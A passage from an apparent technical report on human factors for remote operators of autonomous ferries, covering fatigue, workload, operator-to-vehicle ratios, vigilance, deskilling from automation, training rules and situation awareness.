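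The NASA results support using such models to choose between schedules, as Flynn-Evans and colleagues recommend, but not to decide whether a particular operator is fit to work on a given night. Asking operators how tired they feel is not a reliable substitute, because the crew's reaction times slowed over the mission while their fatigue ratings did not steadily worsen.

The risk of dozing also depends on individual habits. *Fatigue Research workload modelling* (2017), a British study of ships' watch schedules, predicted the highest risk for "morning types" who cannot nap. In its model, they were at risk of brief, involuntary sleep for more than 10 per cent of their working time. A ferry company could use this result by giving its night operators somewhere to nap.

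Reaction-time tests don't measure accident risk directly, so American railway researchers compared fatigue scores with accident records. They separated accidents with human causes from those with other causes, such as broken equipment. A good fatigue score should predict only the accidents with human causes. If it predicted both kinds, it might be reflecting darkness or busy periods on the line instead of fatigue. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006), in *Validation and calibration of a fatigue assessment tool for railroad work schedules*, used this method on crews' work histories for the 30 days before 400 human-factor accidents and 1,000 others. The US Federal Railroad Administration later repeated the procedure with a different model, using 732 human-factor accidents and 1,944 others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fatigue study may help put train hazards to rest*, federal researchers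 concluded that computer modelling could reliably predict when a crew's accident risk rises, and that tired crews play a part in about a quarter of human-factor accidents.

### Akhtar and Utne's network of fatigue and groundings

Maritime researchers have mostly had to work without such a comparison group. Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Human fatigue's effect on the risk of maritime groundings*, built a Bayesian network from 93 investigation reports, all on groundings. They marked each of 63 factors, from crew numbers to language barriers, as present or absent in each report, and used the correlations between factors to set the network's probabilities.

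The paper's main result is the increase in the probability of grounding when an operator is fatigued, which its abstract gives as 23 per cent. But Akhtar's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Human Fatigue on Risk at Sea*, gives an increase of 16 per cent for the same network, and 23 per cent as the chance that a random ship has a fatigued bridge team. Ramos and colleagues also quote 16 per cent, so the two figures were probably confused in the abstract.

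The thesis figures imply that fatigue matters surprisingly little. If 23 per cent of bridge teams are fatigued and their risk of grounding is 16 per cent higher, eliminating fatigue would prevent about 3.5 per cent of groundings. Fatigue should then appear in about 26 per cent of grounding reports, but *Fatigue at Sea* (Akhtar, 2014) found it in 41 per cent of the same 93 reports. Fatigue would have to multiply the risk by about 2.3 to produce that share. Investigators may look harder for fatigue once a ship is aground, or 23 per cent, which the thesis calls a conservative estimate, may be too low. The reports cannot show which explanation is right because they include no voyages that ended safely. The thesis does not claim to give "true numbers", and it seems wise to use the network to compare factors but not to set the size of the fatigue effect in a ferry model.

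The network's ranking of watch schedules depends on whether the analyst holds crew numbers constant. Akhtar and Utne found the least fatigue with a schedule that divides each officer's day into one eight-hour watch and one four-hour watch. The two-watch systems, with six or twelve hours on and the same off, led to more fatigue. But the schedule also affects whether there are enough people for each watch. When the model included this effect, the two-watch systems had the least fatigue and fewer groundings. The best schedule for a fixed crew may therefore be the wrong choice for a company that will change its crew to suit the schedule.

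Project Horizon has a similar complication. In Sweden, its officers on the six-hour schedule were sleepier than those working four hours on and eight off (4.6 against 3.9), and they slept less in each rest period (162 minutes against 211). But they also worked 90 hours that week, compared with 64 for the other group. The four-on, eight-off schedule needs three officers instead of two, so part of its advantage comes from employing a third officer.

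Akhtar's regression analysis of the 93 reports identified inadequate crew numbers and variable working hours as the strongest influences on fatigue. These effects are plausible in direction but not in size. Akhtar writes that inadequate crewing raises the probability of fatigue by a factor of 109, which cannot be right for something already present in 41 per cent of cases. The analysis used logistic regression, which gives multipliers for odds, not probabilities. Even for odds, 109 is suspiciously large. Only about 38 reports involved fatigue, and the fullest regression had 21 variables, so there were about two fatigue cases per variable.

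Reducing fatigue may not be the best way to prevent fatigue-related accidents. In a separate case study, *Modelling the Impact of Human Fatigue on the Risk of Shipping Accidents* (Akhtar and Utne, 2014) found that making lookouts, watch alarms and radio calls from shore more reliable reduced groundings more than reducing fatigue and alcohol misuse did. For the ferry, the equivalent would be an alarm that reliably alerts a drowsy operator. A second operator is a weaker safeguard than it appears if both operators have worked the same nights.

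Accident reports remain a popular source for fatigue models. *Accident data-driven human fatigue analysis in maritime transport using machine learning* (Fan and Yang, 2023), for example, used accident data to build a Bayesian network of seafarers' fatigue. Such data leave out safe voyages, and better algorithms will not fill that gap. A ferry company could fill it by keeping shift and sleep records for ordinary crossings as well as for incidents.

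### Overload, underload and how to measure them

Performance tends to follow an inverted U as workload rises. When workload is low, operators lose focus and need time to understand a problem when one occurs. When it is high, they drop tasks, fixate on one screen or act on the first explanation that fits. Ramos and colleagues apply the curve to the amount of information operators receive, with performance improving up to a point and then falling quickly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, so many alarms sounded within minutes that they overwhelmed the operators.

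Automation can give an operator too much to do or too little. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to remote ship operation, describes a fatal crash at Boston's Logan airport in 1973. The crew were trying to interpret their automated flight director, a display that guides the pilot, and paid too little attention to their height, heading and speed. The review also warns that the operator of a trouble-free ship in open water may become a bored, passive monitor. It repeats earlier advice to keep workload fairly constant and avoid peaks, which is difficult when the machine does all the easy work and leaves only the hard cases to the operator.

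The most common way to measure workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and success. It is cheap and easy to use, but people answer only afterwards, and an average over a quiet hour can hide 20 seconds of high workload. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts the questionnaire to automated vehicles, where people may do very little with their hands but spend a lot of time watching.

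A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. For example, the operator might press a button whenever a device on the wrist buzzes. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. But the extra task adds workload, and in a real control room it might distract the operator at a bad moment. Physiological measures such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity avoid this problem, but they respond to more than workload. A faster heart rate, for example, may be due to a hard task, fear or caffeine.

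These methods can disagree. An on-road study by Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), cited in the AV-TLX paper, found that drivers perceived less workload with automation than in manual driving, although monitoring the automation placed a higher load on them. A ferry company that relied on questionnaires alone might wrongly conclude that its operators could handle another ferry.

Better displays can sometimes help operators without adding to their workload. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised ground and aerial vehicles and received visual, tactile or combined warnings. They rated their situation awareness higher when warnings included touch than when warnings were only visual, and their NASA-TLX workload scores did not rise. In every condition, workload rose and fell with the demands of the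 situation. The self-ratings suggest, but do not show, that participants would have caught more hazards with tactile warnings.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Workload largely decides how many vehicles an operator can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied teams of robots in the early 2000s, proposed an estimate based on two quantities. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on a vehicle each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the vehicle then performs acceptably by itself. The largest number of vehicles, N, is

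N = 1 + NT ÷ IT

Suppose each ferry needs two minutes of attention and then runs for ten minutes without help. While it runs, the operator has time for five others, so one operator can handle N = 1 + 10 ÷ 2 = 6 ferries. The European MUNIN project on uncrewed shipping also envisaged six ships per operator, according to Ramos and colleagues.

The estimate assumes that the ferries need help in perfect rotation. If they need it at random times, some will have to wait while the operator is busy. The operator also loses track of each ferry while dealing with the others, and needs time to catch up when returning to it. If catching up takes one minute, the interaction time becomes three minutes and the formula gives 1 + 10 ÷ 3, or four ferries. The table shows how long a ferry would wait, using a standard queueing model in which all times vary randomly around their averages.

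| Ferries | Chance that the operator is busy when a ferry calls | Average wait | Average wait with an extra minute to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 3 | 32% | 45 seconds | 1 minute 37 seconds |
| 6 | 72% | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 6 minutes 24 seconds |

An operator may therefore be able to handle the workload of six ferries and still be unable to keep them safe. Even with two ferries per operator, there is a one-in-six chance that the operator is already occupied when a ferry is 20 seconds from reaching a kayak. The company should base the number of ferries per operator on the longest time a ferry can safely wait for the operator, not on how many ferries would fill the operator's time.

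In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent.

The formula also helps interpret the ratios that companies publish. For Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per remote assistant, each car would have to go at least 42 minutes without help for every minute an assistant spends on its requests. This is plausible for cars that only need advice and can usually stop while they wait. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, distinguishes continuous monitoring from responding to alerts. Under continuous monitoring, the neglect time is zero, so the formula gives one vehicle per person.

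The estimate also fails during a takeover, because an operator who is steering one ferry cannot attend to the rest. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, discusses a question from earlier research about how many extra operators a control room needs when one person supervising N vehicles has to take over one of them. The answer could be as many as N − 1, one for each of the other vehicles. The company could reduce this number by programming its other ferries to stop or stay at the dock during a takeover, if they can do so safely.

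### Boredom and missed signals

Keeping the waits short leaves the operator idle, for about two-thirds of the time in the two-ferry case above, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

The classic demonstration comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who investigated why wartime radar operators missed submarines. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later one. Most of the decline came early, so a break after two hours would have been too late to prevent it.

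Mackworth's signals were also much more frequent than a ferry's failures. An operator might watch hundreds of crossings without seeing a misclassified kayak, and detection usually gets worse as signals become rarer. A human error probability estimated from a short simulator session, where participants know something will happen, will probably be too low.

Ramos and colleagues describe a simulated radar task in which people who found the work monotonous became slower, while those who did not became faster. This does not prove that boredom caused the slowing, because people who were struggling may have enjoyed the task less. Boredom is also common among drone operators, who do similar work. In a survey that the same paper cites, 92 per cent of them reported moderate to total boredom.

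Researchers disagree about why detection falls. Some think watching is hard work that gradually exhausts attention, so operators need rest. Others think it is too dull to hold attention, so operators need something to do. There is some evidence for giving them side tasks, as the second explanation suggests. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention. The runner-up was distracted for nearly a third of the session, but habitually switched back to the vehicles at regular intervals and scored only 1 per cent lower.

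Side tasks can also be dangerous. When a hazard develops in seconds, checking back every few minutes is too infrequent to catch it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a mobile phone.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the operator's role is clear. An operator on standby, who waits for the system to ask for help, can probably read a book, as long as the alarm is hard to miss and there is time to catch up. A backup operator is supposed to notice what the software missed, and cannot do that while looking away from the camera. The better remedy in this role is to make the watching itself more active. The review of remote ship operation cites a suggestion that operators should actively monitor the weather, the engine and the ship's communications.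 The ferry's operator could also identify boats by hand every few minutes, which would give the company a record of the operator's attention before any failure. The ferry experiment described later is designed partly to test whether boredom measurably slows a takeover.

### Detecting these states during a shift

Schedules and averages are a poor guide to one operator's state at a given moment, so engineers try to measure it directly. Cameras can track eyelids, gaze and head position, and wearable sensors can record heart rate, movement or brain activity. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological signals with behaviour to classify mental workload in a simulated surveillance task, and used the result to trigger assistance for the operator. Combining sources makes sense because each is ambiguous by itself. An operator who stares at one point, for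 example, may be concentrating or half asleep. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) extends the use of several sensors from simulated driving to real trains.

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how useful such a system would be in a control room, because the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the operator is drowsy. Suppose a camera checks the ferry's operator every few minutes, recognises 90 per cent of drowsy moments and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of alert ones. If the operator is drowsy in 2 per cent of daytime checks, then 1,000 checks contain 20 drowsy moments and 980 alert ones. The camera raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a night shift with drowsiness in 20 per cent of checks, the same camera raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones per 1,000 checks, so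 82 per cent are correct.

The operator's schedule should affect how a supervisor interprets a fatigue alarm. A biomathematical model predicts an individual's fatigue poorly, but it can supply a reasonable starting probability for the shift, which the camera's evidence then updates. A Bayesian network can do this calculation, provided that engineers measure the camera system's accuracy on people whose data they did not use to train it. Otherwise the system may partly have learned what particular faces look like when tired, and will be less accurate with a new employee.

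The company also has to decide what happens after an alarm. If it sends operators home without pay, they will learn to hide their drowsiness or cover the camera. A short break while a colleague stands in costs less than a collision and gives operators less reason to defeat the system. This requires a spare colleague, so it also depends on how many people the company employs.

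## Physical and mental skills, training and experience

Skills and physical abilities are lasting capabilities, unlike fatigue and boredom. The operator's role determines which skills and abilities belong in a risk model.

### Capabilities by role

Launching an underwater vehicle from a ship's deck is physical work. The crew steady a swinging load with ropes, release hooks in wet gloves and keep their footing while the ship rolls. They need strength, balance, dexterity, hearing good enough to understand shouts over the engines, and some resistance to seasickness. A mistake can crush a hand or drive the vehicle into the ship's hull.

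Once the vehicle is in the water, supervising it from a desk ashore takes very little strength. The pilot needs spatial reasoning to judge the vehicle's position relative to the net from a flat camera picture and a depth reading, and divided attention to follow several displays. The pilot also has to diagnose odd readings and sometimes intervene before the cause is certain.

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the tasks, not measurements.

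| Capability | Launch from a deck | Direct control | Supervision with takeover | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and balance | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Dexterity | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Eyesight | High | High | High | High |
| Hearing | High | Moderate | Moderate, for alarms | Low |
| Reaction speed | High | Moderate | Low, unless seconds count | Low |
| Resistance to motion sickness | High | High aboard, moderate ashore | Low ashore | Low |
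| Spatial reasoning | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Divided attention | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Diagnosis | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Decisions under uncertainty | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |

Reaction speed matters little for an operator at a desk who has 20 seconds to take over, and the delay on the communication link can be almost as long as the operator's reaction time. Some people get motion sickness even ashore from watching a camera picture that sways with the waves.

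Most physical capabilities matter only up to a threshold. An operator who confuses red and green cannot read the lights that show which way a boat is heading at night, but exceptionally good colour vision gives no further advantage. If the ferry company tests every applicant and hires only those who pass, all its operators have adequate colour vision and the analyst can leave it out of the model. But when eyesight worsens with age, either the company needs to test it regularly or the analyst needs to include it in the model.

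Designers can sometimes remove a physical requirement. Under the IMO's code, audible alerts should guide operators to the display that deals with the problem. Someone who is deaf in one ear would have difficulty locating the display by sound, but a flashing light on it would also guide them there.

### What selection tests can predict

There is some evidence on which mental abilities to look for when hiring operators. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier experiments for the US Air Force in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*. Performance with automation correlated at 0.52 with spatial ability, 0.43 with working memory (holding and using information for a short time) and 0.33 with attentional control (holding attention on one thing and shifting it when needed). The last figure is less convincing because people rated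 their own attention.

A correlation of 0.52 is high for a hiring test, but many predictions based on it will still be wrong. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 67 per cent of people with above-average scores will perform above average, compared with 50 per cent of people chosen at random. The benefit would probably be smaller among applicants who have already passed a similar test, since their abilities differ less.

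These results apply more to supervision than to direct control, because Brady and colleagues excluded experiments in which people steered a drone without automation. The best trait may also depend on the task. Conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring (correlation of 0.19) but very slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07), perhaps because they spend too long on each detail. Operators who watch one ferry may therefore need a different temperament from those who answer calls from ten ferries, though correlations this small are a poor basis for rejecting applicants.

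Brady and colleagues report a correlation of +0.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which would mean that people who bore easily did better. This looks wrong, because they attribute the result to the difficulty of staying attentive, which would require a negative correlation. They may have reversed the scale or dropped a minus sign, so the result does not justify hiring people who bore easily.

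Video game experience had a correlation of 0.30, for unclear reasons. Games might build useful skills, or people who already have those skills might enjoy games more. Brady and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found no evidence that playing improves mental abilities. If gaming doesn't improve them, an employer could use gaming experience as a clue when hiring operators but should not expect to train them with games. The ferry experiment described later compares gamers with seafarers.

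### Skill, training and experience

Skill is what a person can do now, training is the instruction they have received, and experience is what they have encountered on the job. Many models combine these. For example, SPAR-H has a single factor for experience and training, while IDHEAS-ECA has separate factors for training and familiarity with the scenario.

Skills, training and experience should be distinguished because an operator can be strong in one and weak in another. A new ferry operator may have spent a week practising responses to silent camera faults but never worked a real shift. An operator with ten years' experience may know the harbour's currents well but be unable to recognise a silent camera fault. A third may have both training and years of experience but not have steered a ferry by hand for months. Merging the three factors could give all these operators the same rating, although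 they need different help.

Training, experience and skill need different measurements. For training, the company can record what each course covered and when it took place. For experience, it can log which kinds of failure each operator has dealt with. To measure skill, it has to test operators, for example by recording how long they take to identify a simulated fault and what they do next.

In a Bayesian network, arrows should run from training, experience and recent practice to skill, and from skill to the operator's takeover of control. Once a company has tested an operator's skill well, course records add little to predictions of the takeover. They remain useful for operators it has not tested, and for deciding what to change.

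Hours of service are a poor measure of readiness for rare failures. Suppose that a ferry operator supervises 6,000 crossings a year, and that the software misses a kayak without raising an alarm once in 50,000 crossings. The chance that the operator has met at least one such miss after t years is

P = 1 − e^(−6,000t ÷ 50,000)

The chance that the ferry's operator has met a silent miss, the failure the operator is there to catch, is only 6 per cent after six months, 11 per cent after one year and 45 per cent after five. Yet SPAR-H stops treating an operator as inexperienced after six months. An operator could meet a dozen silent misses in an afternoon of simulator training.

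Time on the job still teaches operators things that a simulator may not, such as how the harbour normally looks, which makes it easier to spot something odd. This familiarity does not replace practice at handling failures. A certificate is also limited evidence that an operator can handle them, because it shows that someone passed a particular test on a particular day, and the test may not have included a failure that occurs years later.

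### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Skills can fade when a machine does the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers asked separately about early training and recent practice, then tested the pilots with and without automation. About every two minutes, they asked whether the pilot's thoughts were on the flight.

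The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director's steering guidance off. With both off, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities during the arrival phase. They made altitude errors in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

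The pilots were much worse at keeping track of the flight. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer, and only one flew the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigational error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they often failed to check where they were and work out what came next.

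The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. In 47 of the 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many then handled the problem badly. When one altimeter lagged, the five pilots who did not check the others all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

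Seven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for different ones. Analysts therefore have good reason to check what a course covered before giving an operator credit for it.

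The experiment does not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier or compared them with pilots who flew without automation. A complete loss of reliable airspeed readings might confuse anyone. The simulator's copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, although a real one would. But the pattern fits an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted, but their mental skills, including their memory for procedures, had declined significantly.

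Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigational errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, a ferry company could help its operators keep theirs by asking them to predict the ferry's next manoeuvre. But the study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Weaker pilots may also be more prone to daydreaming, in which case asking them to concentrate would not restore much skill.

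For the ferry, the results suggest giving steering and diagnosis separate entries in the model. Three months without practice might hardly affect an operator's steering but could seriously affect their ability to work out why the ferry has stopped.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Evidence from everyday work is harder to find. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, whether the AI was on or off depended on the date of the examination.

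The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

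The doctors' reliance on the AI is the obvious explanation for the drop, but other changes that winter could also have caused it, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. The study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

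Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection. The statistical adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so it may have missed part of the age difference.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for one of the measures.

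The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The rate of advanced adenomas did not change. That result gives *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, stronger grounds for doubting a real loss of skill, but advanced adenomas are rare, so a modest decline would be hard to detect.

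Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall, so the result may depend heavily on a few people. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent from before its introduction. The doctors may have become less attentive, with the AI only partly making up for it. A change in patients or workload could equally have lowered every result by about 6 points, while the AI raised detection by about 3.

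Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change of state or habit, and recording it in a risk model as lost skill would make retraining seem necessary when a reminder to search carefully might be enough.

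### A Norwegian trial and other recent evidence

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Their 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better than their rate before AI.

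The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary.

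The Polish arrangement more closely matches a remote operator's work, because a takeover is a short period of manual work in the middle of automated work. However, the Polish study is the weaker one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study. An analyst could reasonably include a loss of skill in the ferry model, but should test a range of sizes for that loss, including zero.

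New operators may start work never having learned to do the job without the machine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved a series of problems with AI solved fewer problems than a control group, and skipped more, after they lost access to it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The second result is weak evidence of harm, because people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask for help.

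In the same puzzle study, participants' scores while using AI overestimated their later unaided performance by an average of 0.22 items a minute. A ferry company that judged its operators by smooth crossings would also overestimate their skill, since the ferry's automation is mostly responsible for those crossings.

### Training for failures that rarely happen

To counter deskilling, doctors propose regular practice with the machine off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduling such practice and tracking performance with and without AI separately. They consider some loss of skill acceptable. If a machine reliably does one part of a job, people can reasonably focus on other parts, as long as they keep the skills they need when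 the machine fails or misleads them.

A ferry company could apply this by listing the skills that a takeover requires. Operators may not need to dock by hand in a crosswind if the ferry can always wait offshore for help, but they do need to notice when the automation misreads a kayak, because nobody else will. The company could then reserve its simulator time for practice at noticing such errors. It should vary the faults and introduce them without warning, since the airline pilots seem to have gained little from their refresher training.

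Training also has to keep up with software updates. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, point out that people may not know what an update has changed. They recommend that everyone who works with an autonomous machine understand its capabilities and each team member's role. For machines with more responsibility, they also recommend adaptability, well-calibrated trust and the ability to see a situation from the machine's perspective. Much of this list comes from research on human teams, so it is more useful for planning training than for setting probabilities in a risk model.

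An analyst can account for software updates by recording an operator's experience separately for each version. An operator with five years in the job and two days on the new version would then count as experienced with the harbour but new to the ferry's behaviour.

### Competence rules for remote operators

The STCW Convention, a 1978 treaty, sets international rules for seafarers' training. Marine Link reported, while the IMO was drafting its code for autonomous ships, that the convention does not apply to operators and masters who work ashore. The code itself therefore had to cover their competence.

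Under the IMO's code, remote operators should hold qualifications at least equal to those that the STCW convention requires, and show that they can perform the functions of their post. They should also be trained and assessed in remote operations, and learn how the control room and the ship's systems work. When a company assigns them to a ship, they should become familiar with that ship and their emergency duties for it. Emergency drills should include the control room where appropriate.

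These provisions separate skill, training and experience better than SPAR-H does, because they require a demonstration of ability as well as a course and familiarity with the ship. But the chapter on training does not specify how often operators should practise handling failures, which failures to include, or how quickly they should respond, so an operator could meet its requirements without ever having faced a silent fault.

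Under the code, governments may also accept experience of remote operation in place of time at sea when seafarers renew their certificates, and they could measure that experience in hours. This is fair to people who work ashore, but time at a desk is no better than time at sea as evidence that someone is ready for rare failures. STCW certificates for officers last up to five years, and in the earlier example more than half of the ferry operators would work that long without encountering a silent miss.

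The training chapter sets no eyesight or hearing standard of its own. Operators who qualify through STCW would normally have to meet the convention's medical standards, which suit work aboard a ship and might exclude someone who could supervise one well from a desk. Under the code, companies should not give remote operators any task that they cannot perform safely and effectively from the control room. Some jobs therefore cannot move ashore, and launching a vehicle from a deck would usually be one of them.

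National authorities can add more detail. The UK Government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* breaks the job into separate competences and lists ways to demonstrate them. Candidates can demonstrate competence in monitoring the safety of remote operations through one or more of an approved course, simulator training, practical training or an examination. This flexibility means that a candidate could rely on an examination alone, which is a sensible test of terminology but a poor test of whether they would notice a small craft such as a kayak.

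The IMO's voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version to enter into force, after a period for governments and companies to gain experience with the voluntary one. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the IMO's safety committee planned to set up a working group in December 2026 to organise that period. If companies use that period to record how qualified operators perform in unannounced drills, the mandatory code could require a tested level of skill instead of relying on certificates and time served.

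## Situation awareness and trust in the machine

A skilled, well-rested operator can still miss a takeover, either because they don't know what is happening (a problem of situation awareness) or because they know and expect the machine to handle it (a problem of trust). Both are harder to model than fatigue or training, because they don't appear in shift logs or course records, and researchers disagree about whether they cause failures.

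### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used theory of situation awareness, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels, which are perception, understanding and projection. Each level builds on the one before, so an operator who has not seen a kayak cannot predict its movements. But an operator can also fail at a higher level after succeeding at the lower ones.

Suppose the ferry's software has classified a kayak as driftwood and the ferry is holding its course. If the operator misses the kayak because they are reading an engine display, or because spray on the lens hides it, the failure is one of perception. Another operator might see the kayak but assume that the software has identified it and that the ferry will give way, which is a failure of comprehension. A third might realise that the ferry will not give way but think there is a minute left when there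 are only 20 seconds, perhaps because a wide-angle camera makes objects look farther off than they are. This is a failure of projection, and the operator takes over too late.

An accident record might look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A second camera would help the first operator. The second needs a display of how the software has classified each object, and the third needs a countdown to collision. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had trouble mainly at the higher levels. They noticed nearly every faulty instrument but often failed to work out what the fault meant for the flight.

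Workload affects awareness too. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, their situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased. This supports an arrow from workload to awareness in a risk model, at least for busy operators. Idle operators may also have poor awareness, since people soon start to miss rare signals on a quiet watch.

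### Testing what operators know

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes it without warning and the screens go blank. The operator then answers questions about the situation at that moment. For the ferry, a question about perception might be how many boats were within 200 metres. A question about understanding might be which of them the ferry was giving way to, and one about projection might be which boat it would have met next. The simulator records the right answers, so the experimenter can score each level separately.

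Freezing the task might change how people work. Endsley tested this in two studies and concluded that the interruptions were not intrusive (*Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, 1995). A bigger practical difficulty is that a precise score requires many questions. If an operator answers 7 of 10 correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. With 70 of 100 correct, the range narrows to about 60 to 80 per cent. The test also requires a simulator, because real harbour traffic cannot be paused for questions.

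Real-time questions can be asked without freezing the task. A colleague questions the operator over a headset while the screens stay on, and the experimenter records how long each answer takes and whether it is right. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew it or knew where to look. Knowing where to look may be enough for a remote operator, who has little reason to memorise a speed that is always on the screen. But a question can change what it is meant to measure. For example, asking whether there are any small craft ahead prompts the operator to look for them.

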